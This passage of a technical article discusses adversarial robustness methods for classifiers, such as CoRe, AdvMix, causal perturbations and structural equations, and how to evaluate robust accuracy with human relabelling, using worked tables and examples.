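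One experiment tested the method on detecting glasses in photographs of celebrities. In the training set, photographs of people with glasses were compressed more heavily, so low image quality predicted glasses. One test set kept this pattern and the other reversed it.

| Training | Error, same pattern | Error, reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2% | 65% |
| With the CoRe penalty | 13% | 28% |

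The network had relied heavily on image quality. The penalty reduced this reliance but made the network perform considerably worse when low quality still went with glasses. In another version, each group contained copies of one photograph at different compression levels. The penalty worked better with these groups, while adding the same copies to ordinary training made no noticeable difference. Low quality was still correlated with glasses in the copies, so the useful information was which images belonged together.

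The groups also limit what the method can correct, because it treats everything that stays constant within a group as content. If most people with glasses in the training data are men, a network could use a person's sex as a cue for glasses, and the penalty wouldn't discourage this because sex doesn't vary between photographs of one person.

### Mixing styles with a generator

When no pairs or groups are available, a generative model may supply the style changes. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, use StyleGAN, a network that produces images from a list of numbers called latents. In faces, the coarse latents control features such as pose, while the fine ones mainly control colour. Their method, AdvMix, treats the fine latents as style:

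1. Find the latents that reproduce a training image.
2. Keep the coarse latents and replace the fine ones with a random draw.
3. Adjust the fine latents to increase the classifier's loss, staying close to the draw.
4. Repeat this from several draws, and train on a misclassified result with the original label.

They compared this with RandMix, which uses random styles instead of searching for them. One experiment used red, green and blue digits, with each digit's colour tied to its class in the training data but not in the test data. They also varied how often each colour appeared in the generator's training data.

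| Colours in the generator's training data | RandMix | AdvMix |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 88.55% | 85.07% |
| 99% red | 83.18% | 85.02% |
| 99.9% red | 53.56% | 85.00% |

A generator trained mostly on red digits seldom produces green ones, so random sampling rarely corrects the classifier's mistakes on them, but an adversarial search can find the rare colours. On photographs of faces, AdvMix raised accuracy at detecting smiles from 90.22% to 92.29%, so robustness to these changes did not reduce ordinary accuracy.

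The method depends on the fine latents having no effect on the label. Gowal and colleagues admit that finding such a representation is "rarely possible", since people don't always know which variations should affect the label. Which variations should affect it also depends on the task. For example, AdvMix can add make-up to a face, which should not affect a smile detector but would change the correct label for a make-up detector. Wong and Kolter note that it is not obvious what a set learned this way will capture.

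Diffusion models can produce realistic changes too. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a diffusion model in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* to explain a classifier's decision by showing what changes to the picture would alter it. They start from the graph in *CausalAdv* but reverse the usual threat model, altering content while trying to hold spurious features fixed. A second network estimates the spurious features, and the method penalizes any change in the label predicted from them. It also projects each step back into an ℓ∞ ball, so it still relies on a norm bound.

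### Perturbations that follow a causal graph

For tables of data, researchers can sometimes write down the causal model. Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces*, define the permitted changes through its equations. Suppose income depends on schooling as follows:

schooling = U₁
income = 2 × schooling + U₂

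Someone with 12 years of schooling and an income of 30 has noise terms U₁ = 12 and U₂ = 6. The method recovers these terms, changes them within a ball of radius Δ, and runs the equations again. Raising U₁ by 1 adds a year of schooling and raises income to 32, because income depends on schooling in the equations. An ordinary norm ball would let schooling change without affecting income.

For a linear classifier with weights w, the penalty becomes Δ‖wᵀF‖_q, where the matrix F turns noise terms into features. In this example, wᵀF is (w₁ + 2w₂, w₂), so the penalty includes schooling's indirect effect through income. For other classifiers, Ehyaei and colleagues use a similar bound based on the gradient of the loss.

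They also set the distance between values of a protected attribute, such as race, to zero, because the attribute should not matter. The set therefore always includes a person's counterfactual twin, the record that the equations give when only that attribute changes. A linear classifier treats all such twins alike only if wᵀF₁ = 0, where F₁ is the attribute's total effect on the features, which is again the condition w_s = 0. The paper concludes that the classifier must ignore every variable that the attribute affects, but the condition also holds when the weighted effects cancel. If a protected attribute took the place of schooling in the example, weights of 2 and −1 would meet the condition.

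On the Adult census dataset, the share of people whose prediction could change within a radius of 0.05 fell from 21% with ordinary training to 7% with the method, while accuracy fell from 80% to 78%. On the COMPAS criminal justice dataset, the share fell from 21% to 6% and accuracy from 68% to 63%. Nearly all of the improvement came from treating twins alike. When the protected attribute stayed fixed, the share of people with unstable predictions was 4% to 5% on both datasets, with or without the method.

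The experiments assume a known causal graph, which is a demanding requirement even for tabular data. The graph also doesn't establish that changes in the other noise terms preserve the label, so a perturbation allowed by Δ, like one allowed by ε, may change the label.

### How much must be known in advance

If g were exact and no two contents could produce the same image, one could invert g to find the content of a new image and look up its label. A training method that requires a perfect separation of content and style therefore assumes most of what the classifier is supposed to learn.

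Partial knowledge is much easier to get. A photographer who changes a lamp knows that the objects in the room are the same without having to name them. A database of celebrities records which photographs show the same person, even though it wasn't built to study glasses. In both cases, we learn something about style from how the images were collected that we might not learn from the pixels alone.

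A model can also learn part of the separation from limited information. In the Deep CAMA experiments, Zhang and colleagues labelled the training digits as clean or manipulated, but did not label how any digit had moved. When they set the manipulation variable to its clean value, the model redrew shifted digits in the centre of the image without changing which digit they showed.

For tabular data, estimated structural equations may be good enough. In *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) consider sets of whole data distributions in which the noise may change but the structural equations stay the same. A set based only on the causal graph could include distributions where a very weak influence has become strong, and using the equations prevents this. They prove that results based on estimated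 equations converge to the correct ones as the data grow. The guarantee requires additive noise and no hidden common causes, and data alone may not reveal whether these conditions hold.

### When a style change alters content

A learned set can leave out real style changes or include changes of content. Leaving out a style change is usually less serious. A classifier trained on a set that covers lighting but not rotation gains no protection against rotation, but its training labels are all still correct. Including changes of content makes some of the labels wrong.

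For the linear predictor, suppose the generator mistakenly moves content by 0.2 whenever it moves style by 1. The penalty is then r|w_s + 0.2w_c|, and allowing unlimited changes forces w_s = −0.2w_c. The predictor has to give style a negative weight to cancel the change in content. In the regression example, the best weights that meet this condition are about (1.21, −0.24).

| Weights | Squared error, correlation 0.9 | Squared error, correlation 0 |
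|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), from a correct generator | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| (1.21, −0.24), from the faulty one | 0.021 | 0.111 |

On data like the training set, the faulty generator seems to do little harm. The error is about five times as large when style no longer tracks content, which is the situation the method was meant to prepare for. Limiting the style change reduces the damage, because the predictor doesn't have to cancel the error completely when r is small.

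Adversarial search can make the problem worse because it looks for images that change the classifier's prediction. If a generator occasionally turns a neutral face into a smiling one, a good smile detector will change its prediction on those images. The search then selects them, and using them with their original labels trains the detector to classify smiling faces as neutral. The search that helped AdvMix find rare green digits would also find the generator's rare mistakes, while random sampling would include them only as often as they occur.

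### What a sound evaluation reports

Both approaches assume that permitted changes preserve the true label. Researchers can check this on a sample, for example by attacking 1,000 test images and asking people what each altered image shows.

| What people see | Images | Network keeps the original label |
|---|---|---|
| The original class | 900 | 800 |
| Another class | 60 | 45 |
| Nothing recognizable | 40 | 20 |

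The usual robust accuracy would be 865 out of 1,000, or 86.5%. On the images that kept their true label, the network makes 100 sensitivity errors, for an accuracy of 88.9%. On the images that changed class, it makes 45 invariance errors, and its accuracy is at most 25%. Checking only the images that fooled the network and removing the invalid ones, as Bartoldson and colleagues did, would give 865 out of 965, or 89.6%, and the 45 invariance errors would still count as correct answers. The sample should therefore include images on which the attack failed.

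SCOOTER asked people whether an image looked modified, but a test of whether an alteration changes the label should ask them what the image shows. People should see the altered image without the original and be able to answer that it shows none of the classes. They should also label some unaltered images, since people make mistakes on those too. A few hundred images are enough to detect a common problem but not a rare one. If people relabel none of 300 randomly chosen images, the true rate of label changes could still be as high as about 1%.

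An evaluation that uses a norm ball should compare ε with the label-changing radius ε*(x). Nobody can measure ε*(x) exactly, but when people assign an altered image to another class, its distance from the original is an upper bound on ε*(x). Researchers should report how many originals have an upper bound below ε and how thoroughly they searched, since the automated attack on MNIST missed many class changes that hand editing found.

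A radius in a generator's latent space needs the same check, and its units are even harder to interpret. Wong and Kolter set their radii to cover a quarter, half and three quarters of the encoded changes in their data. This ties the radius to real variation but doesn't show whether some changes within it also alter the class. Researchers could show people images from several radii, including ones found by an adversarial search, and report the radius at which people's labels start to change. They should also test on real style changes that the generator never saw, as Wong and Kolter did with their three extra corruptions.

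Testing for invariance errors requires a separate attack, because ordinary attacks search only for changed predictions. The test needs images whose content someone has deliberately changed, such as the altered MNIST digits, and new labels from people. Explanation methods like the one by Qiao and colleagues could produce some candidate images, but they steer each image towards a new prediction from the network under study, so they would tend to miss changes that this network ignores. The images would therefore have to be used to test other networks.

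Each score also needs a comparison with the same network trained without the defence, because an undefended network may miss changes of class too.
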